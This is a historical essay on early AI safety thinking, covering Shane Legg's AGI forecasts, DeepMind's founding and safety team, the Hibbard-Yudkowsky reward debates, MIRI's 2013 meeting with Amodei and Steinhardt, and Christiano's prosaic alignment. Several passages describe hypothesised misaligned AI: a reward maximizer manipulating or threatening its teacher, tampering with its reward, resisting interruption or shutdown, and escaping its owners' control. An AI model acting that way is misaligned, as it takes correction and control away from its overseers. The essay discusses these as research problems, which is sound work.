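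Legg then used the theory to argue that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, because it would "by definition" be able to achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments. He adapted Lord Acton's remark that power corrupts, writing that "power amplifies intention". The outcome could be an age of prosperity or a disaster, depending on the intention and on how well people had prepared. He added that societies had taken centuries to accept even moral principles that now seem obvious, so they could not expect to settle the ethics of superintelligence quickly.

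Legg's argument is simpler than Omohundro's. He did not try to show that a reward-maximizing machine would resist being switched off or gather resources, so his case rests more on the machine's power than on its being a maximizer, even though he defined intelligence in terms of maximizing reward. Anyone who accepts that definition has largely agreed already that a superintelligent machine would be powerful, but can still doubt that anyone could build one or that its intentions would be bad. Legg wrote little in the thesis about how bad intentions would arise.

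Legg called the Singularity Institute perhaps the "premier organisation" working on the safe development of powerful AI. He also noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. The institute, in turn, included one of Hutter's papers in its core reading.

Neural networks had only a small part in the thesis. Legg listed them among a dozen techniques that might "suddenly advance in a dramatic way", and discussed brain simulation and artificial evolution at much greater length. But he was already impressed by evidence that the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain, uses much the same learning method everywhere. The neocortex has nearly the same six layers throughout, and when experimenters rewired newborn ferrets so that visual signals went to the auditory cortex, that region learned to process them. If one method could learn both sight and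 sound, AI researchers might need to find only that method.

### The forecast of December 2009

By the end of 2009 Legg was a postdoctoral researcher in neuroscience at University College London, and his predictions had become more definite. In his post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years and predicted that they would reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. The first prediction was close. The fastest machine in 2020, Japan's Fugaku, reached 0.44 × 10^18 on the benchmark he used, and an American machine passed 10^18 two years later. Legg saw finding the right algorithms as the main remaining problem. He thought faster computers would help with that too, because researchers could use them to search for algorithms and could make do with less efficient ones.

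Neuroscience made Legg hopeful about the search. The brain seemed to use temporal difference learning, a method AI researchers already knew, in which the learner predicts how much reward is coming, makes a new prediction a moment later, and uses the difference to correct the earlier one. The brain also seemed to switch between planning with a model of the world and relying on habits that need no model. Many people had told Legg that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, but evidence that the brain relied on it suggested otherwise. He argued that each such hint from the brain greatly narrowed the range of designs worth trying.

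The hints did not extend to the cortex, and he expected deep belief networks or similar methods to fill its role. A deep belief network is a stack of layers, each of which learns to model the activity of the one below, mostly without labelled examples. He had read that graphics cards trained large ones about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. His thesis eighteen months earlier had barely discussed neural networks, but he was now counting on them, or on closely related methods, for the hardest part of the design.

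He thought human-level AGI was most likely to arrive in 2025, but his average date was 2028 because he gave some weight to the 2030s. He put 90% of his probability between 2018 and 2036.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, objected to Legg's 90% figure. He asked whether most people of similar ability and knowledge would give similarly clustered dates. If not, he said, Legg needed a good explanation for the disagreement. Legg replied that few people followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for AGI and also thought about the growth of computing power. The very few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he conceded that this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman then pointed out that Tenenbaum, who had expertise in both AI and neuroscience, disagreed. Legg hoped that Tenenbaum was right, but said that cognitive science usually struck him as shaky and speculative,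 "almost like philosophy rather than science".

Shulman had the stronger argument. People who study the brain in order to build AGI and expect computers to keep getting faster will tend to expect AGI fairly soon, so their agreement adds little evidence. The history of the forecast also counts against such a narrow range. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had first made it more than twenty years earlier, as a software engineer who had just read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The evidence from neuroscience and deep belief networks therefore supported a date he already had. The date may still be right, and it looks far more plausible now than it did to most researchers then, including Hinton and Bengio, who by Legg's account thought him "pretty crazy".

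### The 2011 interview

In 2011 a LessWrong contributor emailed AI researchers a list of questions about risk. Legg, by then a co-founder of a company trying to build AGI, gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no catastrophe halted progress. In 2009 he had left at most 10% for all the years after 2036, so he had moved some way towards Shulman's position on the range, though not on the middle date.

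The interviewer also asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Legg said that humans would probably die out eventually anyway, so the timing mattered. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The question assumed that the AI had been built badly, though people often quote these figures as his overall probability of doom. He thought prolonged mass suffering was quite unlikely, because a superintelligence that decided to get rid of people would probably do it efficiently. He named AI as his top risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

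He was less sure than Good or Yudkowsky that there would be a sudden intelligence explosion. He expected the human team that understood a human-level system to scale it up first, and the system to improve itself only after that. He thought this self-improvement might be very fast, or might be impossible because even an ideal algorithm could gain less and less from extra computing power.

Legg's main disagreement with the Singularity Institute was about what to do. The interviewer asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so they could hardly prove that one would be safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but although he was himself a theorist of AIXI, he expected abstract analysis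 to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. One reader objected that people can study a range of possible designs, and check them for safety, without building any of them. That objection is fair if researchers can describe the designs in advance, but Legg doubted that they could.

He said that the field needed much more money, but that the larger obstacle was cultural, because serious study of the risks would stay on the fringe until researchers expected AGI within their lifetimes. He also worried that by the time the mainstream took the risk seriously, companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

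At the end of that year he predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022, more than two years later than he predicted. It was a single network that could caption images, chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it could not process sound.

Legg has since kept both the 50% chance and the year from his 2011 forecast. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports an interview he gave about two years before that date. "Minimal AGI" means a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. To qualify as minimal AGI, a system must pass all the typical human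 tasks, and teams of people with full access to its workings must then fail to find a weak point after months of searching. His explicit distinction between the two levels makes it easier to judge whether he was right.

He has become more hopeful about AI safety. In 2023 he told TIME that he saw a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would have solved the problem of making powerful AI behave as its creators intend. He said that later work had dealt with many of the difficulties early researchers foresaw, such as getting a machine to understand human values, and that many pessimists had not changed their views despite this. This fits his expectation in 2011 that safety research would become useful once researchers had real systems to study, as they did by 2023.

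### Thiel's money and Google's terms

Legg met Hassabis in London in 2009. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer, places the meeting at a lecture on AI safety. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, whom TIME describes as a progressive activist and a childhood friend of Hassabis. Their stated aim was to solve intelligence by developing AGI and then use it to solve humanity's problems.

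Hassabis and Suleyman left less evidence than Legg of what they thought about extinction at the time. Hassabis took the subject seriously enough to attend the lecture and go into business with Legg. Suleyman's background suggests a broader interest in how technology affects society, but that is weak evidence about whether he feared superintelligence in 2010. It is safer to say that all three were committed to building AGI carefully than that the other two shared Legg's probability estimates.

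DeepMind's founders found their first large investor through people who worried about AI. According to *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, on the Substack blog Millicosm, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced the pair to PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Hassabis had about a minute with Thiel at a party in August 2010 and used it to talk about chess. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), he said that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two have the same nominal value.

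Thiel put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843*. At the 2009 summit he had said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, rather than a robot uprising. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who did worry about AI, invested later and on a smaller scale. In a comment on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund had joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

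According to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, on LessWrong, Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. Hassabis disliked spending time raising money and agreed, without much enthusiasm, to join Google. Google paid about $600 million for DeepMind in January 2014.

DeepMind's founders made safety a condition of the sale. Google promised not to use the technology for weapons and to accept independent oversight of any AGI. In the year before the deal, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. 9to5Google, drawing on the *1843* article, reports that the agreement gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might create. In remarks on the Oxford Martin School's website, Tallinn said that Google's offer was not the best financially and that DeepMind accepted it partly because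 of the promised board. If so, the founders gave up money for safety. But Tallinn also said that he had not been privy to the details of the negotiations. Google also offered computing power, which an AGI company would want regardless of safety.

The terms proved weaker than they sounded. Google never made clear who sat on the board, and in 2021 The Verge reported that a different body, staffed mostly by senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's future work. Hassabis has since not fully kept the military commitment, as his biographer acknowledges in an interview summarized by TBPN Digest. Hassabis also told the biographer that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward, because competition, now including China, made it hard for one company to slow down. Legg had described much the same danger in 2011.

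### From AIXI to a safety team

DeepMind's early research suited Legg's definition of intelligence. When the 2011 interviewer asked which milestone would put human-level AI within five years, Legg suggested a machine that learned a wide range of games from raw sights and sounds and applied what it learned in one game to others. In 2013 DeepMind announced a neural network that learned several Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score. It used the same design for every game, as a test of general ability requires, but the researchers trained a separate copy for each one, so nothing carried over. The company had bet on combining deep learning with reinforcement learning rather than on scaling. According to the LessWrong review, it underestimated the scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while.

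Legg led the company's technical work on AGI safety, and TIME reports that he used job interviews to warn applicants about the risks. He wanted to see how they reacted, since many people found such talk "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, now DeepMind's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him left her worried about her children's future.

Several of the people who did the safety research came from Hutter's circle, where work on AIXI had already raised the relevant questions. In his 2012 article, Hutter imagined putting an AIXI brain into a humanoid robot that received rewards from a human teacher. He expected the robot to manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward, and probably to improve itself. He left open whether pure reward maximizers would be friendly or "egoists, psychopaths, and/or killers". He doubted that the robot would hack its own reward signal, reasoning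 that this would soon kill it, but he referred readers to a paper in which Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had argued that a reward maximizer would tamper with its own inputs if it could.

Orseau had known Legg since Lugano, and Legg thanked him in the thesis for discussions. He joined DeepMind and in 2016 published work with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute on a version of the off-switch problem. If operators keep interrupting a learning agent, it may learn to avoid the interruptions because they reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong showed that one common learning method already avoids this problem and that a small change fixes it in another method. Jan Leike, Hutter's co-author on the computability of AIXI, finished his doctorate under him at the Australian National University and joined DeepMind the same year. Tom Everitt, another of Hutter's doctoral students, wrote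 his thesis on safe AGI and joined in 2018. Legg recruited Hutter in 2019.

Their training was theoretical. In a talk published as *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, Hutter said that AIXI was possibly still the only model of superintelligence that researchers could study rigorously, and that work on its safety went back 10 to 15 years. At DeepMind they also tested existing learning systems. In 2017 Leike, Everitt, Orseau, Legg and four colleagues released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of eight small grid games. Each game tested for a particular fault, such as disabling an off switch or causing needless damage on the way to a goal. In four of them, the agent saw one score, while a second, hidden score measured what the researchers wanted. Neither of the two standard deep reinforcement learning agents they tested solved the games satisfactorily.

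## Disputes over learned systems between MIRI and its critics, 2001 to 2014

Yudkowsky was arguing about the difference between what a machine is rewarded for and what its designers want long before DeepMind built its gridworlds. From 2003 he argued with Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Hibbard expected superintelligent machines and thought they could be very dangerous, but he wanted to make them safe by training them. Ten years later Amodei and Steinhardt, then young researchers at Stanford, argued with Yudkowsky over many of the same points.

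### Training a machine to value happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected fixed rules of conduct such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He argued that rules are ambiguous and that a superintelligent machine could search them for loopholes like a lawyer. He proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines as their source of reward. Human happiness would then reinforce whatever behaviour produced it. Hibbard himself saw some of the dangers, such as that a machine that maximized average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people.

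Yudkowsky's first objection was about self-modification. In *Re: FAI and SSSM* (2002), he argued that a simple reinforcement learner would delete its own reinforcement system as soon as it could edit itself, because reinforcement changes its goals. Omohundro later made much the same point about his chess robot.

In May 2003 Yudkowsky criticized the reward itself. He wrote that a machine rewarded for signs of happiness could drug people or replace them with quintillions of tiny mannequins, and that it would seem to work until it had the power to do so. He called Hibbard's design "invariably fatal". Hibbard (2003) replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that any truly intelligent machine would have a model of the world that connected happiness with family, food, freedom and friends. He said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but that he had never considered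 replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

The dispute intensified in 2006, when Yudkowsky used Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure in a draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He compared it to a story about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained the network on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then classified another 100 photographs perfectly. In the Pentagon's tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence trained on smiles might likewise fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. He never found an original source for the tank story and warned that it might be untrue.

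Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that such a machine would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, answered that telling two images apart is easy, but sorting them as the trainer would is a different problem. If the trainer labels three human smiles as positive and some frowns, cats and boats as negative, both "human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit the labels. The two rules give different results only once the machine encounters a molecular smiley, and nothing in the training data favours either rule.

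He also counted the possible rules. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into positive and negative. Any practical set of examples is consistent with an enormous number of these rules, and which one the machine learns depends on its learning method.

In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) replied that people broadly agree on what counts as a human, and that a machine rewarded for matching their judgments would learn to match them. He had bet on learning but not on deep learning, and he complained that Yudkowsky had portrayed him as relying on simple neural networks, which he considered inadequate for intelligence.

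Hibbard had the better case on recognition. Networks trained on huge collections of pictures and text now distinguish smileys from faces much as people do, even though countless other rules would fit their training data. But Yudkowsky also pointed out that a superintelligence with a perfect smile detector could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Better recognition wouldn't prevent this, because smiles are only a sign of what Hibbard wanted.

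Hibbard eventually conceded something close to this in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), where he wrote that his machine would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem, and declared the smiley-face argument moot. Yudkowsky had raised the possibility of drugging people nine years earlier, so the concession was larger than Hibbard made it sound.

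### Karnofsky and "tool AI"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute as an adviser to donors. He had already written on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off, but that the institute was not a strong place to give. He set out his reasons at length on LessWrong in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He found the institute's case for its own importance wrong and poorly argued, thought its work might raise the risk of a catastrophe, and doubted that it had the right staff and structure. He also rejected the argument that a small chance of the institute being right justified a donation.

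Karnofsky's second objection started the longest debate. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximize. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky called such software a tool, as opposed to an agent that acts on its own plans, and thought the institute had neglected the possibility that advanced AI would be a tool. If it was, he reasoned, people could test it safely and use it to help with the harder safety problems, which they would otherwise have to solve by pure theory.

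Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and said that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group.

Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently powerful planner is dangerous even if it only gives advice. In his example, a tool designs a facility for curing malaria. The plan might include a small AI, because that is an effective way to cure malaria, under a label such as "malaria curing efficiency modulator". The users might build the facility without understanding the explanation. Karnofsky restated the argument fairly and called it a good one. If nobody can read the plan, people must trust it or throw it away, and any program clever enough to explain it to them may be an agent capable of manipulating them.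 But he thought this showed only that tool AI might fail. He still considered tool AI the normal way to build software, and so thought it deserved much more of the institute's attention.

### Why MIRI studied a design it did not expect to come first

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky brought two friends to a meeting with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser: Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. Karnofsky said the three friends often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad, without really knowing what it was. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript of the meeting.

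Muehlhauser said early on that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but MIRI was working on mathematical logic and self-modifying agents. He explained the choice by comparison with autopilots, where engineers who need guarantees about a system's behaviour use a different architecture from those who want something that works with little effort. He believed that a safe AGI would need an unusual design from the beginning.

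Yudkowsky added that he had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project thirty years later with results that would make its system safe. He knew of no technique for turning an arbitrary powerful system into a friendly one. He thought the builders would have to care about safety from the start, far more than any existing project did. Muehlhauser's other reasons were that nobody else was doing the technical work and that it attracted cleverer people and more academic interest than research on strategy did.

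This reasoning is coherent, but it works only if careful builders finish first or persuade everyone else to wait. Hibbard had made the same criticism in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), where he found it hard to imagine the institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. At the meeting Muehlhauser called this objection "quite a reasonable one". Yudkowsky said he didn't really think in those terms, and simply tried to direct resources at the problem. Karnofsky thought the problem was too big for a team trained by Yudkowsky and needed an academic field the size of string theory.

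Steinhardt doubted that safety had to come first. He described a sliding scale between adding safety later, which would take more technical work, and building it in from the start, which would take less technical work but much more persuasion. Amodei asked at what level of a system safety began to matter. He imagined that within 10 or 20 years Google had built a statistical vision system as good as the human visual cortex, though nobody could say exactly how it worked, and asked whether it would be unsafe to put that module into a friendly AI.

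Yudkowsky was more relaxed about opaque perception than his writings on neural networks suggested. He was "basically happy" to include a learned module if its learning algorithm was well understood and it only formed beliefs about the world. He became nervous when a learned component chose actions, and most of all when it chose changes to the system's own code. He also worried much more about present-day algorithms if they ran on a computer the size of the moon. The disagreement over perception was therefore small. But both men imagined a machine assembled from separate parts. Developers later trained large language models first to predict text and then to act for reward, using the same weights for both, so it is hard to classify such a network as a module that only forms beliefs.

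### What a good test record can show

The sharpest technical dispute was about statistics. Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could make a system robust without strong assumptions, and doubted that logical methods would scale to human-level AI. Yudkowsky said, "I trust statistical guarantees to do what the guarantee actually says." He would happily bet on the next trial succeeding if the first thousand had succeeded and all the trials were independent draws from the same distribution.

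The arithmetic supports him. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of passing n trials and then failing the next is

(1 − p)^n × p

For n = 1,000, this probability can't exceed about 1 in 2,700, whatever the value of p. But the formula assumes that p is the same for the last trial as for the others. If a system moves from the laboratory to the world, or becomes far more capable, p may change, and then the limit no longer holds.

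Self-modification adds a second difficulty, because errors can accumulate. Suppose each rewrite has a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of corrupting the system's goals. The chance that the goals are intact after 1,000 rewrites is then 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. Yudkowsky therefore wanted something like a mathematical proof at the core of self-modification. The proofs would cover the machine's reasoning, which would itself deal in probabilities. They would not cover the outside world, for which he thought logic was a poor fit.

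Steinhardt objected that the world changes all the time, so a system that broke whenever conditions changed would never become very intelligent. He pointed out that the brain usually keeps working when it loses a part. Yudkowsky replied that brains do go wrong outside the conditions they evolved in, and mentioned high-fructose corn syrup. He also suggested that schizophrenia had been rarer among our ancestors, which Amodei said seemed very hard to check. Amodei argued that most of the AIs that could end the world might first make some crippling mistake about how the world works, and so never become a threat.

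Yudkowsky's best reply was that observation corrects a machine's false beliefs but not its values. A machine that predicts that things will fall upward will soon observe that they don't. If someone changes a tenth of its utility function, no observation will show the machine that the changed part is wrong. His example was a machine that makes people happy because that is its only way of making them smile, and later finds a way to produce smiles directly. Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei said its model of the world was brittle. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could tell happiness from smiles perfectly well, and that its programmers had misunderstood it.

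That answer avoids the contradiction Hibbard had complained about in 2006. Steinhardt came close to accepting the answer later in the meeting, when he said that an AI would form concepts of the things people care about, but that nothing would connect those concepts to its actions. He was right that capable systems must cope with a great deal of change, but as Yudkowsky argued, this ability does not guarantee good goals. Steinhardt and Amodei later co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which lists failure under changed conditions as a research problem.

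Yudkowsky did worse at predicting what other researchers would do. Steinhardt thought people would have strong commercial reasons to teach machines goals that are hard to write down, and pointed to programs that inferred a driver's goals from their driving. He admitted he knew of nobody working on the general problem. Yudkowsky said he expected this would still be true in thirty years, but within four years Amodei and Christiano were training networks on human judgments of the networks' behaviour.

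### Oracles, transparency and Gwern's criticism

Steinhardt preferred to discuss an oracle, or question-answering machine, rather than Karnofsky's map. His oracle would translate an English question into logic and probability, consult a large database and reply. He believed Amodei found such a machine quite plausible. Yudkowsky said that an oracle with no goals might be possible, but would take about 50 years longer to develop than a friendly AI. He expected people and AIs to build advanced AI together, and did not see how a machine without goals could help design itself. This surprised Amodei, who had thought Yudkowsky considered such a machine unsafe or incoherent.

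Amodei and Yudkowsky agreed that much depended on transparency, meaning how well people could see what a system was doing inside. According to MIRI's summary of the meeting, Steinhardt and Amodei thought it should not be too hard to examine an oracle's internal state. Yudkowsky thought researchers always looked for algorithms that worked and only afterwards tried to interpret them, and that if interpretation proved difficult, they gave up on it and used the algorithms anyway.

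A year after Krizhevsky's network won the image contest, Yudkowsky told Steinhardt that neural networks were still around, "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt replied that they were the hottest thing around. Yudkowsky tried to set deep belief networks apart as a newer and better-understood method, but Steinhardt called them a rebranding. Yudkowsky then said that people were now happy to have methods with theoretical justifications and transparent internals, and Steinhardt agreed. Both were too hopeful on this point, since the networks that followed were much larger and very hard to interpret. Yudkowsky's remark about researchers using what works described the next decade better.

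Gwern later judged that Amodei's 2013 outlook had aged badly and made his founding of Anthropic ironic. Gwern thought Amodei had expected neural networks to have no particular goals, or goals that would be easy to align, and had expected it to be easy to build networks that look things up in a database and reason about them transparently.

This criticism is partly unfair, because the database was Steinhardt's example, although Amodei did not disown it. Amodei also said that he could hardly imagine a system that didn't weigh alternatives and score them, and that a machine might pursue goals internally while aiming only to print an answer. But Gwern is right that Amodei was clearly too optimistic about transparency. Amodei had proposed asking a system to print its predictions and plans, and shutting it down if they looked bad. This would work only if the printout were truthful and people could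 understand it.

Yudkowsky's 50-year timetable looks even worse. Language models that mostly answered questions, but also helped programmers write code, arrived long before anybody had a friendly AI. Developers then trained them to act as agents, so his doubt that useful systems would stay tools has held up better.

### Rational agents and the off switch

Late in the meeting, Yudkowsky posed a problem he could not solve. He wanted an agent that pursues a goal and can modify itself, but has no incentive to stop people from shutting it down. Steinhardt suggested a program that checks an input every thousand instructions and halts if it reads a one. Yudkowsky found this uninteresting because the check belonged to the machine the mind runs on, and the mind could build itself another machine without it. He was concerned with agents that would see a hand reaching for the shutdown button and block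 it.

Steinhardt said that he worried whenever Yudkowsky said "rational agent", and that classical decision theory was "a bad framework for AI". Yudkowsky replied that his assumptions were very mainstream. He thought that an AI might begin as a loose collection of rules of thumb and later turn itself into something with a utility function. Steinhardt disagreed and suspected that Amodei did too, which Amodei confirmed.

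Neither of them dismissed the risk. Steinhardt accepted that specifying what a machine should value was "a pretty real problem", and both took part in a long discussion of how to prevent manipulation. The following January, Steinhardt and Muehlhauser discussed how to interest other researchers (*01-21-2014 conversation between Jacob Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser on MIRI strategy*, 2014). Steinhardt would start with badly engineered software and the growing reliance on autonomous systems. He thought decision theory was unlikely to be relevant, was not convinced that anyone needed to prove systems safe, and disagreed with the orthogonality thesis as he had seen it on MIRI's website. He considered both optimism and pessimism about the outcome reasonable, and said that nobody needed to be confident of disaster to justify working on safety.

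Steinhardt favoured turning vague wishes about a system's behaviour into exact specifications and developing better tools for interpreting what machines learn. He also wanted a continuous series of problems, from existing systems up to much more complex ones. Muehlhauser thought this approach had a limit, because nobody could safely test a self-improving AGI, switch it off, adjust it and test it again. Steinhardt thought AI was very unlikely to be only ten years away, and said he would choose the same problems whether it was 20 years away or 100.

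### Colleagues, outsiders or novices

Yudkowsky treated Hibbard as a novice and a warning to others. In *Magical Categories* he wrote that Hibbard's reply illustrated how anybody could talk about AI morality without passing a test, and that most people hoping to work on AGI were "utterly unsuited to the task". But he had offered to link to Hibbard's rebuttal in his chapter. *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize* (Hobson, 2012) reports that the institute later gave Hibbard the prize for "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", the paper that replaced his 2001 idea. Hibbard wrote in 2019 that the paper had since been largely forgotten.

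The 2013 visitors had a friendlier reception. They joked at length about whether Yudkowsky could build a superintelligence that did not believe in the number 17. Steinhardt drafted the summary, Yudkowsky rewrote the statements of his own views, and MIRI published it only after everyone was satisfied.

On friendly AI itself, however, Yudkowsky still regarded most newcomers as novices. He said that people invented theories without asking, as a computer-security expert would, how they could fail, and gave Karnofsky's Google Maps idea as an example. Karnofsky protested that he had never offered it as a finished proposal, and Yudkowsky said he found such disclaimers unconvincing. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that Karnofsky lacked self-criticism. He also asked Yudkowsky for an example of his special skill from outside friendly AI, saying it was circular for Yudkowsky to argue for the field's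 importance from his own ability in it. Steinhardt thought that Yudkowsky was judging people by whether they agreed with things he considered obvious.

Karnofsky had a simpler explanation. He thought outsiders' ideas were poor because they had spent very little time on the subject, and he expected people to become much smarter about it once the field gained some credibility. The safety research that machine-learning laboratories took up over the next few years, some of it by Amodei and Steinhardt, supports his view.

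When Karnofsky met MIRI again in January 2014, Yudkowsky asked whether they disagreed only because they pictured the arrival of AI differently. According to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky thought that was possible. He added that it was "certainly on the table" for his side to put some resources into the problem, as Open Philanthropy later did.

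## Prosaic alignment and the objections to it

Paul Christiano worked with MIRI before he argued against its choice of problems. In 2013 he, Yudkowsky and two others wrote a paper in mathematical logic on how a reasoning system could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. In November 2016, as a graduate student, he argued for what he called prosaic alignment, the aligning of AI that is built with present-day methods and requires no new discoveries about the nature of intelligence. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went on to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team that worked on aligning language models.

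### The argument of November 2016

Christiano's first premise was that people might build "prosaic" AGI, which would match human behaviour without revealing anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance at more than 10%, partly because learning with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well. Sutton later gave much the same reason in "The Bitter Lesson".

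He then argued that nobody would know how to align such a system. Its builders would probably train it by reinforcement learning, which needs a reward that is easy to calculate. He imagined such a system running an organization for profit. The organization might sell cheaper widgets, but it might also influence government policy and manipulate or extort people. The shareholders would benefit as long as they controlled the hardware and the reward signal, and the law could restrain the organization while it was weak. Stronger versions might escape both the shareholders' control and the law. He returned to this kind of gradual failure in "What failure looks like" in 2019. Developers could agree to use only handicapped systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage. He thought people would probably cope, but he saw a significant risk that they would not.

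The third premise was that researchers could start work at once. If prosaic AGI involves no new insight into intelligence, waiting for it will not supply one. Researchers who waited would learn which network designs and training tricks had worked, but the alignment proposals he knew of hardly depended on those details. He also argued that waiting could help only so much, even if each possible design needs a different alignment solution. If the most likely design has a 25% chance of being the one used (an invented figure), a researcher who bets on it today will be right one time in four, so knowing the answer in advance would make the work at most four times as efficient.

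Finally, he thought the work was worth doing even if prosaic AGI was unlikely. Other kinds of AGI would probably use many of the same techniques and share some of the same problems. Prosaic AGI was also more likely if AGI came soon, when others would have less time to do the work. He guessed that an hour of alignment research matters about ten times as much if AGI arrives within 15 years. Suppose that prosaic AGI has a 10% chance and would arrive within that time, while every other kind would come later. Multiplying each chance by the relative value of an hour of research gives 0.1 × 10 = 1 for prosaic AGI and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for all the others together, so prosaic AGI would deserve slightly more than half of the effort.

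This is a conditional bet. Christiano was choosing a problem to work on in case present methods sufficed, not forecasting that scaling would work. Someone who gave present methods a 15% chance of sufficing could accept every step of his argument. "Prosaic" also covers more than scaling, since it allows better network designs and training methods as long as they involve no new understanding of intelligence. He could therefore make the argument three years before Kaplan's scaling law, and without settling whether Yudkowsky was right to doubt neural networks.

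### Iterated amplification

Christiano's main technical proposal, iterated amplification, is a way to train AI on tasks that people cannot judge. A person can tell whether a robot has done a backflip, but not whether an economic policy is the best available. To produce a training signal for such tasks, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives those to copies of the AI being trained.

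*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the idea on small puzzles. One is like predicting where a card will end up after a machine shuffles 64 cards the same way some number of times. The expert can look up what a single shuffle does. For a longer sequence, the expert asks the AI where the card will be halfway through, then where a card starting from that position will be after the same number of shuffles. If the total number is odd, the expert looks up one more shuffle.

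- At first the AI answers at random, but the expert can work out two or three shuffles alone. The AI trains on those answers until it can give them directly.
- The expert can now handle four to seven shuffles. For seven, the expert asks the AI about three, asks about three more, and looks up the last one. The AI trains on these answers too.
- The same procedure then covers 8 to 15 shuffles, then 16 to 31, then 32 to 63.

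The expert never takes more than three steps, yet the AI ends up answering questions about 63 shuffles directly. In practice the stages overlap, and a second network learns to imitate the expert so that the expert has to answer far fewer questions. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the scheme by Ajeya Cotra, likens it to AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Go's rules decide who won, but amplification has no outside score, so the goal has to come from how the expert splits questions and combines answers.

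On all five puzzles, the AI learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, but each question took about twice the computation. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

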